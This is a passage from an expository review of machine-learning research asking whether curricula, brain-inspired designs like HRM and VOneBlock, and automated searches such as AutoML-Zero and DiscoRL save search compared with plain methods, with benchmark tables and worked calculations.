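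Curricula were the most popular approach in the opening round, tried by 13 of the 31 teams (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Teams sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity, or how hard they were for another model to predict. Some enlarged the vocabulary in steps, as Bengio and colleagues had. One curriculum entry did well, but most brought no consistent improvement. A team that systematically tested many kinds of curriculum won a prize for its negative result.

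A transformer with a modified architecture won both text-only categories. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 0.74 on the combined tests, compared with 0.60 for the best of the organisers' standard models and 0.71 for Llama 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tests emphasised grammar, and Llama 2 was still better at general language tasks. Unlike a child, the winner was trained on the same text more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total, so it saved data but used a lot of computation.

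For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the training data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) reported that curricula were again the most common approach, but changes to the architecture or the training objective again did best. These are some of the results for models trained on 10 million words, and higher scores are better. The human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers.

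| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard training | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | 54.0 to 57.3 | 9.5 to 18.9 |
| GPT-BERT with an active curriculum | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| Mixture of experts (MoEP) | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Training on the hardest missing words | 58.3 | 8.4 |

The curriculum entry was more human-like than the organisers' versions of GPT-BERT but worse at language, though the models may have differed in other ways. The top language score came from a method that trains the model to fill in hidden words in a sentence and hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict, which is closer to the reverse of a child's order.

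GPT-BERT was trained with something like a curriculum, using passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of training, then 256, then 512. This resembles the growing memory of Elman's network. Charpentier and colleagues did not test how much it contributes. A simpler reason to start with short passages is that attention takes much less computing on them.

The 2025 BabyLM round also allowed entrants to use a larger model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model scored 54.4 on language tasks, while GPT-BERT scored 63.0 after training on the same amount of ordinary text. The 2026 round kept the limits of 10 and 100 million words and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

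Curricula may perform poorly partly because children don't really hear language in the order the curricula use. Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot (2025), in *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, examined transcripts of conversations with children of different ages and found no strong differences in grammar between the age groups. This supports Elman's remark that a child's surroundings don't supply sentences in stages. Some of their curricula helped models predict how people read, but most of the improvement came from dropping sentences that could not be classified grammatically.

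### Order in large training runs

Results from larger models are slightly more favourable to curricula. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes tests of five ordering strategies and six measures of difficulty in language-model pretraining. Its results support using a curriculum as a warm-up, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that easy examples help most in short runs.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on 300 billion tokens each. It compared random order with three curricula based on language, one of which used the age at which children learn each word. The models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order. But the curricula made training more stable, mostly in the smaller models, which were running out of capacity.

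If that pattern continues, curricula will matter least for the models developers spend the most on. The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. The largest models in use have far more than 410 million weights, so the benefit to them could be very small, but nobody can determine its size from these experiments.

Many developers of large models save their best text, such as carefully chosen mathematics, code and reference works, for the end of pretraining, when they also reduce the size of the weight adjustments. They reason that good text is scarce and that what a model learns last is least likely to be overwritten. This sorts text by quality rather than difficulty, and it owes little to how children learn. To measure the effect of the order, a developer would have to compare the run with one that used the same documents shuffled throughout. Comparing it with a run that never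 included the good documents would not separate the effect of the order from the effect of the text.

Much of the evidence for curricula likewise mixes the effect of choosing examples with the effect of ordering them. In a small demonstration, Bengio and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 50 points and reduced its error from 17.1% to 16.3% by using only points on the correct side of the true boundary. They acknowledged that this involved no curriculum, and it also required knowing the true boundary in advance. Together with the mislabelled photographs and Güven and colleagues' filtered sentences, this result suggests that choosing good examples helps more than ordering them.

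Wu and colleagues' results for full-length training correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, meaning no saving. Their short runs did show a gain, but they measured it as accuracy after a fixed number of steps, which can't be converted into a compute saving without knowing how much longer an ordinary run would have needed. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues allowed a factor of about 3 for better training data. A curriculum also takes work to prepare, because someone has to score the examples, often by training other models, and find a schedule that works. A developer who tries 180 schedules to save a tenth of one training run uses more computation than they save, unless the schedule can be reused on much larger runs.

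### Tasks that get harder as the learner improves

The order of training matters far more in reinforcement learning than in word prediction. A network that predicts words gets a correction from every sentence, however difficult, but a reinforcement learning agent that never reaches the reward may learn nothing.

Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and receives a reward only at the end. Acting at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Suppose instead that a trainer starts it one choice from the end until it succeeds, then two choices from the end, and so on. If the agent remembers what it has learned, only one choice is new at each stage, and it needs about two attempts to get that right. It learns the whole sequence in about 40 attempts. This reduces the number of attempts by a factor of more than 10,000, and each additional choice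 roughly doubles that factor.

Real tasks are rarely this simple. The trainer has to place the agent near the goal, which usually requires already knowing the route, so some of the saving comes from the trainer's knowledge. Most tasks also give some reward for partial success, so the agent would need fewer than a million attempts even without starting near the goal.

The best level of difficulty also changes as the agent learns. Some methods for training language models on mathematics problems have the model attempt each problem several times and reinforce the attempts that did better than the rest. If the model makes eight attempts with a 1% chance of success on each, all eight fail 92% of the time, and comparing them teaches it nothing. With a 50% chance, all eight succeed or all eight fail less than 1% of the time. For these methods, this calculation supports Bengio and colleagues' 2009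 proposal that a learner should concentrate on examples at the edge of its ability.

Competitive games supply this kind of curriculum without a teacher. Because TD-Gammon played against itself, its opponent improved as fast as it did. Tesauro did not have to decide which positions were easy or when to move on to harder ones.

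## Do recent designs modelled on the brain beat plain ones?

Researchers disagree about how much the study of brains has contributed to AI. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that a better understanding of biological brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines. Part of their argument is that few of the vast number of possible designs work, so researchers need a guide, and the brain can serve as one because it already works.

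Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, proposed to speed up the search by using the optimization that evolution has already done. They point out that animals have been evolving the ability to perceive and move for over 500 million years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. They infer that most of the work in building general AI is matching animals, and that going from there to human intelligence would be a much smaller step. As a test, they suggest an artificial beaver that builds dams as a real one does. Developers have since made much of their progress with language models, which have no body, without first matching animals' ability to perceive and move.

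Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the same history and concluded that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. He notes that even convolution's shared weights depart from the biology, because the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded had receptive fields of different sizes and shapes. More broadly, he argues that researchers can't find a principle in recordings of neurons unless they know what kind of structure to look for, and that this knowledge has often come from other fields, such as information theory.

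The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that AI moved further from the brain when developers gave up recurrence for the transformer, which has no internal sense of time. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou argues that neuroscience can suggest what to try, but that turning its findings directly into algorithms is difficult and often brings only small gains.

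Much of this dispute is about who deserves credit, but even an idea that came from the brain saves search only if it works better than what researchers would otherwise have used. Testing this requires removing the borrowed part, leaving everything else unchanged and retraining the system. The people who propose brain-inspired designs don't always run this test, but other groups have run it for some well-known designs.

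### A model with a fast and a slow module

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the clearest recent case, a model known as HRM. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, and HRM imitates this with two small transformers, one fast and one slow, which have 27 million weights in total. The fast module updates its state at every step, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state. The slow module updates only after the fast one has taken several steps, and the model's answer comes from the slow module's state.

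In the standard setting, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The model repeats this sequence up to 16 times, starting each time from the states it last reached. During training, it receives a correction after every repetition.

Wang and colleagues gave biological reasons for most of this. They related the regular corrections to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs, and they linked the learned rule for stopping to psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking. Backpropagation through a recurrent network normally works back through every step, which they considered implausible in a brain. HRM instead works back through only the last step of each module.

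The HRM paper tested its model on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three examples of an unstated rule, and the solver gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved 21%. But that transformer lacked both the hierarchy and the repetition, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

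Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the cortex of mice, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over. If λᵢ is the variance of the activity along direction *i*, then

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is 10 when activity varies equally along ten directions, and close to 1 when it varies almost entirely along one. In the trained HRM, the ratio was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a threefold difference, compared with a difference of about 2.25-fold between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex. An untrained HRM had no such difference between its modules. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is correlational. It shows that the slow module's activity became more varied during training, but not that the variety helped the model solve puzzles.

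### Removing the hierarchy

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which the testers considered impressive for such a small model. They then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM on the public puzzles. With no repetition, the two performed equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

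Repetition made far more difference. Letting the model refine its answer once raised its score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from repetition during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

Engineers already had the repetition, the part of HRM that mattered most. ARC Prize points out that HRM resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also applies the same transformer repeatedly and learns when to stop. This weakens the case for crediting the brain with the repetition too, which a defender of HRM could make because Wang and colleagues related it to feedback loops in the cortex.

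Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, went further and removed the slow module, the brain-inspired part. They gave the fast module eight layers instead of four to keep the total the same. The simpler model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Measured in running time, the hierarchy's compute-equivalent gain was about 0.4, so it wasted computing.

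### A smaller model without the analogy

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept HRM's repetition but dropped its biological justification. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network and keeps two states, one for the current answer and one for the intermediate working. The network updates the working several times, then uses it to improve the answer.

TRM, with 7 million weights, solved 44.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while HRM, with 27 million, solved 40.3%. On difficult Sudokus, TRM scored 87.4% and HRM scored 55.0% after training on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them. Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time to see what each contributed to the Sudoku score.

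| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the two states, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| Working split into several states | 77.6% |
| One state for both answer and working | 71.9% |
| Backpropagation through the last steps only, as in HRM | 56.5% |

HRM's shortened backpropagation, which its designers liked partly because a brain might do something similar, lowered accuracy by 31 points. Using separate networks lowered it by five. Keeping two states did help, which is the best evidence in the table for something like HRM's hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains this benefit without biology, on the grounds that a model with only one state has to store its answer and its working in the same place.

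TRM applies its layers more often than HRM, so part of its lead could have come from extra computation. But with a similar number of layer applications, HRM reached only 61.6% on the Sudokus.

TRM won first place among the papers in the 2025 ARC Prize competition (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Part of its score on the benchmark came from a generic technique, voting among answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this voting added about 11 points, more than twice the gap between TRM and HRM.

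General-purpose models have surpassed these scores. Jolicoeur-Martineau's own results already listed 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for xAI's Grok-4, which has over 200,000 times as many weights as TRM, and later general-purpose models have scored far higher. Such models can also attempt puzzles that are new to them, whereas HRM must first train on a puzzle's examples. TRM did not improve when it was made larger, because the larger network overfitted the small set of training puzzles. *Mela* (2026) tries to fix this by bringing back a hierarchy based on neuroscience.

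### Matched tests in 2026

HRM and TRM differ in many ways, so other groups ran more careful comparisons. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared models with separate fast and slow modules to models with one shared module, giving both the same number of weights and the same training. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on Conway's Game of Life, in which the model predicts how a pattern of cells develops. Results on arithmetic puzzles were nearly identical.

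The choice of which steps to backpropagate through, a purely technical one, mattered much more. Two versions of the arithmetic experiment backpropagated through the same number of steps, but different ones. Accuracy on problems with larger target numbers than any in training was 18% in one and 71% in the other. Shakhvalieva and colleagues combined the best choices in a model with one shared module, which scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Their comparison of whole models deserves some caution, because the ARC-AGI-1 scores they give for retrained versions of HRM and TRM match the published ones to the decimal. That doesn't affect their separate test of the hierarchy.

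In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added more hierarchy to HRM, TRM and a related model by inserting an extra state between the existing levels, without adding weights. They found no consistent advantage. But they had only one graphics chip, and every version solved almost none of the puzzles, so the experiment is very weak evidence either way.

The brain-inspired side can take some comfort from Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. They found a way to make do with one state by updating different parts of it at different speeds. Each number *s* in the state follows the rule

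new *s* = (1 − *a*) × old *s* + *a* × network output

A number with *a* = 1 keeps only the latest output. One with *a* = 1/49 changes slowly, keeping about 81% of its old value after ten steps. The model computes its answer from only the slower half of the numbers.

With the same data, weights and computation as TRM, this model solved 92.1% of the Sudokus at its best, against 88.3% for TRM. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 50.0%, about five points above TRM's published result. After training, it solved 91.2% of the Sudokus. That fell to 81.9% when every number changed at the same speed, and to 55.0% without any averaging. Using a range of speeds therefore added about nine points, at least on Sudoku and over two training runs.

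Wang and colleagues set out to copy three features of the brain, including its different timescales, so they may have been right that timescales matter, even though two separate modules were unnecessary. But neuroscience may not have been needed to find this out. Glass and colleagues cite recurrent networks from 2007 and 2014 that already used slow averaging or several speeds, and they explain the benefit as protection against memorising the training puzzles.

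### Grid cells and navigation

Rats have grid cells near the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular pattern. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to keep track of its position from its speed and direction, and some of its units developed similar patterns. They then built the network into a reinforcement learning agent that looked for goals in virtual mazes. The agent did better than comparison agents without grid-like units and better than an expert human player, and it took shortcuts when they became available.

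Besides the general idea, neuroscience supplied the training task, which was to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, two other kinds of neuron that researchers had found in rats. The grid patterns also depended on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training.

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grid patterns. The patterns depended on choices made by hand, such as the shape and width of the simulated place cells' responses, and real place cells don't clearly have the shape required. Researchers who knew what grid cells look like could keep adjusting the settings until the patterns appeared.

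Schaeffer and colleagues studied position tracking and did not repeat the maze experiments, so the DeepMind agent's advantage may well have been real. But if networks without grid patterns track position just as well, an agent might get the same benefit from any accurate estimate of its position. The maze experiments also don't show how the advantage would change with a much larger agent.

### A simulated visual cortex

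Brain-inspired design has done better in image recognition. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of several convolutional networks with VOneBlock, a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. Its filters imitate simple and complex cells, with properties taken from recordings in monkeys, and its outputs vary randomly, as those of neurons do. The team trained only the later layers and compared each network with a version that kept the ordinary first stage.

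| Test images | ResNet50 | ResNet50 with VOneBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Common corruptions, such as blur and fog | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial attacks | 16.4% | 51.1% |

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to a picture, calculated to mislead the network. The simulated cortex tripled accuracy under attack, barely improved it on ordinary corruptions, and lowered it by four points on normal photographs. That drop fits Neyshabur's remark that fixed filters of this kind do worse than learned ones.

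The usual defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. In the same study, it gave about as much protection against attacks as the brain-based design but lost more accuracy on normal photographs. It also takes several times as much computation, because new attacks must be computed throughout training, so knowledge of the brain probably did save computation here. Dapello and colleagues removed parts of the block one at a time and found that every part contributed. Much of the protection came from the random variation, though, and engineers can add noise to a network without knowledge of the brain.

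Designs modelled on the brain no longer seem to produce the most robust networks. Researchers have since made most of their progress by adversarially training larger networks on more data.

### Protecting old knowledge

Replay is one way to stop new learning from erasing old knowledge. Brains seem to have another, which is to make some synapses harder to change after learning. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited this as the inspiration for elastic weight consolidation. When a network moves from task A to task B, the method minimises

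error on B + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge.

Suppose task B requires the sum of two weights to rise by 1, and task A depends 100 times as strongly on one weight as on the other. The method changes the more important weight by about 0.01 and the other by about 0.99. A penalty that treats all weights equally would change each by 0.5 and do about 25 times as much damage to task A by the same measure.

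Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method did better than this kind of equal penalty, which they used as a control. It also let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though not as well as a separate network for each game. The method borrows from the brain the idea of protecting important connections. Its formula comes from Bayesian statistics, in which what the network learned from task A serves as the prior for task B.

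Elastic weight consolidation failed a harder test in 2019. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks on the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. Networks using the method scored about 20%, the same as networks with no protection against forgetting, because they recognised only the last pair. Methods that used a form of replay, mixing imitations of the earlier digits into later training, scored about 90%.

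### Wiring copied from a fly

Copying a brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, seems to be the most direct way to borrow from evolution. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network whose connections follow those between 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system. The connectome showed which cells connect and by how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how quickly each cell responds, so the team found these values by training the network to detect motion in videos. Its units then behaved much like the corresponding neurons in 26 earlier studies.

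This is impressive neuroscience, but it isn't evidence that knowledge of the brain saves search in building AI. Lappalainen and colleagues wanted to explain how flies see, not to build a better motion detector than an ordinary network. They also needed standard machine learning to fill in what the connectome left out. Even a complete diagram might not show a developer what to copy. The Transmitter draws a comparison with ChatGPT, whose developers know every connection and weight but still don't deeply understand how it works.

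## What do machines find when they search without human ideas?

Most of the comparisons so far are between a newer human design and an older one, such as the transformer and the LSTM. To measure how much search a human idea saves compared with having none, a researcher can have a program draw designs at random and count how many it tests before one works. Several groups have run automated searches for learning algorithms, but all of them gave the program some human help.

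### Counting a saving in bits

An algorithm is acceptable if it does at least as well as some reference design. If one in *N* randomly drawn candidates is acceptable, the density of acceptable algorithms is 1/*N*, and a random search has to test *N* candidates on average to find one. An idea that leads straight to an acceptable algorithm therefore saves a factor of about *N*. In bits, the saving is log₂ *N*, because each bit of information halves the number of remaining candidates. A tenfold saving is about 3.3 bits.

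Most ideas only narrow the search. If one in *M* of the remaining candidates is acceptable, the idea shortens the search by a factor of *N*/*M*, which saves log₂ *N* − log₂ *M* bits. In the earlier example of the lamp with three switches, assuming that only the number of switches turned on matters leaves 16 of the 256 possible rules, which saves four bits.

The density depends on how good the reference is and on how the program draws its candidates. The same algorithm might turn up once in a thousand draws if the programming language has a command for most of it, but once in a trillion if the program has to build it from arithmetic. Any measurement of an idea in bits therefore depends on the search space someone chose.

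### How rare learning algorithms are

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured this density for simple learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program in three parts. "Setup" prepares a small memory, "Predict" turns an input into an answer, and "Learn", which also sees the correct answer, changes the memory. The full list of instructions had 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a number. It contained no derivatives or machine learning concepts.

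The easiest task was to learn the weights when an output is a weighted sum of eight input numbers. The reference was linear regression trained by gradient descent. Its Learn part needs only four instructions: subtract the prediction from the correct answer, multiply this error by the learning rate, multiply the result by the input, and add that to the weights. In random search, about one program in 10^7 beat the reference, which corresponds to 23 bits of search. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits.

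The search behind these figures already had a good deal of human help. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that the known solution uses, and fixed the length of each part to match it. Without these restrictions, random search would have found nothing. In later experiments, each instruction in Learn could use any of 58 operations. As a rough estimate of how much the restriction on operations helped, letting the four instructions of linear regression use all 58 instead of the four they need would have given about 44,000 times as many combinations, or another 15 bits. The true difference is probably smaller, since some of the extra combinations would also work.

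A forty-bit search, or about 10^12 trials, can be easy or infeasible depending on how much compute each trial takes. The AutoML-Zero programs were so small that one processor core could test up to 10,000 of them per second. At that speed, 10^7 programs take 17 minutes on one core, and 10^12 take just under three hours on 10,000 cores. If each trial instead meant training a language model with 10^17 FLOP, about what Gundlach and colleagues used for their largest model, 10^12 trials would take 10^29 FLOP, which is 200 times the largest known training run as of mid-2026.

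### What a guided search costs

Real and colleagues used random search mainly as a baseline. Their main method imitates evolution and starts from a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it picks about ten programs at random, copies the best one, usually makes a random change to the copy, and removes the oldest program. A change may add or delete an instruction, change what an instruction works on, or rewrite a whole part of the program.

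On the easy regression task, evolution was only five times as efficient as random search. The comparison counted at most one success per evolutionary run, so it may understate evolution's advantage. The gap widened greatly on harder tasks. When the data did not follow a straight-line rule, evolution still found solutions but random search found none.

A density in bits therefore doesn't directly give the number of trials a guided search needs. Suppose an acceptable program requires 40 yes-or-no choices. If the program is useless until all 40 are right, every kind of search needs around 10^12 trials. If each right choice improves the score, a search that tries one change at a time needs at most 40. Evolution's fivefold advantage on the regression task is worth 2.3 of its 23 bits, which suggests that partly correct programs gave the search little guidance there. On harder tasks, Real and colleagues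 found that evolution made useful intermediate discoveries and built on them. The density is best read as an upper limit on how much search an idea saves. An idea that would save a factor of 10^12 over random search may save far less over a search that can improve step by step.

### Backpropagation from scratch, with hints

The best-known result from AutoML-Zero is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation. Real and colleagues generated training data with small "teacher" networks and used evolution to search for a program that could match them. With only one teacher, evolution produced a program with the teacher's weights written into its code. With 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and evolution produced a two-layer network and the instructions for training it by backpropagation.

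This experiment also gave the search strong hints. The program could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and the data came from a neural network, which favours a neural network as the solution. The result shows that evolution can assemble backpropagation from the right operations, but not how long the search would take if unnecessary ones were included.

Real and colleagues then removed those hints. They allowed dozens of operations and programs of any length, and replaced the teachers with real pictures that the program had to sort into two classes, such as cats and trucks. The search ran on 10,000 processes, half using photographs from CIFAR-10 and half using handwritten digits. At the speeds they report, a five-day run would test around 10^13 programs. In 13 of 20 runs, evolution found an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes not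 used in the search. They tuned the best algorithm and compared it with two standard methods, each tuned with as much computation as the whole search had used.

| Pictures, two classes at a time | Linear method | Two-layer network | Evolved algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| House numbers | 59.6% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
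| Fashion items | 97.9% | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The evolved algorithm adds noise to its inputs, multiplies pairs of inputs together, scales every weight update to the same length, and makes its final predictions with the sum of its weights from every training step. Engineers had already developed versions of all these techniques.

Evolution also found known techniques when they suited the task. Real and colleagues started it from a working two-layer network. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, much like dropout, while none of 30 did with 800 examples. When training had to be quick, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. If separate runs keep finding a technique, the people who first thought of it probably saved the field fewer trials than its usefulness would suggest.

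But the algorithms these searches found performed poorly. The best one classified 84% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when choosing between two classes, while Neyshabur's convolutional network classified 88.8% correctly when choosing among ten, though the network had more pictures to learn from. AutoML-Zero could not have found convolution, because its programs could not express it. They had no loops, so evolution had to discover every layer of a network separately. They also handled one example at a time, which ruled out batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals using a whole group of examples.

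People also chose the tasks, divided each program into Setup, Predict and Learn, and set the order in which those parts run. They supplied vectors and matrices ready-made. They made the search about 20 times faster by skipping programs that behave like ones already tested and stopping tests of bad ones early. And they had to read the winning code closely to work out which of its numbers to tune for new tasks.

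### Search spaces that people have already searched

In neural architecture search, a program looks for a good arrangement of layers but doesn't change the rest of the learning algorithm. The building blocks are usually layers that experts designed, such as convolutions, and the program trains every candidate by backpropagation.

People have removed so many bad designs from these search spaces that random search does well in them. Real and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Li and Talwalkar, among others, as evidence that advanced search methods are often only slightly better than random search in the same space. If one design in ten is acceptable, the program has only 3.3 bits left to find. The resulting network may be excellent, but most of the search happened earlier, when researchers decided what to put in the space.

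According to Real and colleagues, better search spaces cut the hardware needed for comparable architecture search experiments from hundreds of graphics chips to one within two years. That reduction is a factor of a few hundred, or about eight bits, and it came from human insight into where to search.

### Learning a rule for reinforcement learning

The central idea of temporal-difference learning is to correct a prediction using the learner's own next prediction. An automated search can test whether a program, and not just a person, would find this idea.

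*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a neural network trained to act as the learning rule for other networks. The network developed a way of using its own predictions to guide learning. Although the search used only toy tasks, the resulting rule also worked to some extent on Atari games.

However, the designers had made this discovery much easier. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the rule's inputs: the reward, the discount, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the learner's predictions for the current state and the next one. These include nearly everything in the formula for the prediction error. The program had to discover how to combine them and what the predictions should stand for, but not that the prediction for the next state might be useful.

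Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the same approach on a much larger scale in DiscoRL, a system they described in *Nature*. An agent in DiscoRL chooses actions and also makes extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A separate network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to define what the agent should learn from its experience. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its learning targets are useless. Many agents then learn different games under the same meta-network. The program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved their results, makes that change, and repeats the process. The search follows a calculated direction instead of testing random candidates, so it gives no estimate of density.

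A rule that DiscoRL learned on 57 Atari games also worked on two new collections of games. The team then trained a new rule on all 103 games and tested it on three others, including the dungeon game NetHack. Across the benchmarks, the rules matched or beat the best algorithms people had designed, and they improved as the training games grew in number and variety. They also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in the search. Some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how uncertain the agent's choice of actions would soon be.

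According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), the search on 103 games used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours. Each core can perform at most about 6×10^13 FLOP per second, so the total was no more than about 3×10^22 FLOP. That is less than AlphaStar's training took and over 18 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. The total leaves out earlier attempts that failed, and the comparison with evolution favors DiscoRL because people supplied the games, the rewards, the networks, and backpropagation, which trains both the agents and the meta-network.

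Gaspard replaced one of these contributions, the human-designed games, with 16 games that random neural networks generated. The rule trained on them beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, so training on random games can improve a learning rule. But the deep Q-network, the algorithm from 2015, did better than the trained rule on most games, including all six that people had designed. Gaspard used about 150 times less experience than DiscoRL needed for its Atari rule, so a longer run might narrow the gap. The random games still depended partly on human ideas, because Gaspard kept only those on which a version of the deep Q-network could learn to beat simple patterns of action.

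### Evolving a network that learns quickly

Animals inherit both a learning rule and connections shaped by evolution. Searches like DiscoRL, which start every agent from scratch, leave out these connections. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) studied such inherited connections in small networks, using a method they call evolutionary conditioning.

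Each generation of networks trained briefly by gradient descent, and those that did best afterwards became the parents of the next generation. The new networks inherited the weights their parents had *before* training, with small random changes. Because a network could not pass on what it had learned, selection favoured starting weights from which networks learn well. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

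One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. An ordinary network took an average of 1,597 passes through the data to learn them. A network conditioned over 4,000 generations took 148, about one-eleventh as many. Before this final training, the conditioned network was no better at the task than when evolution began.

The search used far more training than it saved for any one network. If the population stayed at 100 networks, each trained for 100 passes in every generation, the search took 40 million passes to save each later network 1,449. About 27,600 networks would have to use the result before the search saved training overall. Evolution is in a better position because every newborn of a species benefits. A developer is too, because copying a good set of starting weights takes almost no computation.

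The journal *eLife*, which published the experiment with its reviews, judged the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that go through repeated short rounds of training with added noise but no selection, to see whether selection contributes anything, and doubted that a genome could carry a full set of weights. Another reviewer considered the method a rediscovery of existing work. The evolved network was also tested only on the task it had evolved for. A newborn animal has to learn many things its ancestors never encountered, and an 11-fold saving on one familiar task doesn't show that evolution can produce such a general head start.

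### Searches run by language models

A language model that proposes designs has trained on research papers and code, so its first guess draws on decades of human search, unlike a search that starts from an empty program.

Symbolic evolution, which changes programs at random and keeps the better ones, has to test many candidates even when it starts from good designs. Goldie and colleagues give the example of the symbolic search that discovered the optimizer Lion. A single run tested 30,000 candidates, although it started with optimizers that people had written. Searches that use language models typically test tens of candidates rather than thousands. If they find equally good algorithms, which will depend on the task, the model's knowledge of the literature reduces the number of candidates by a factor of about a hundred, or seven bits, on top of the saving from the human starting point. When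 Goldie and colleagues tested such a search on components of reinforcement learning, it worked well only if the model started with a good algorithm.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the work between a language model and an ordinary evolutionary search in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed a network for each of 17 tasks, testing up to 160 versions. Its designs alone beat the best published results on ten tasks. But the model soon stopped finding improvements, so the team had it split each design into as many as 20 slots, with up to eight interchangeable parts for each. The evolutionary search then tested up to 160 combinations. This lowered the error on one image task from 45.1% to 38.7%, and the complete system beat the best published results on 11 tasks. These are single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

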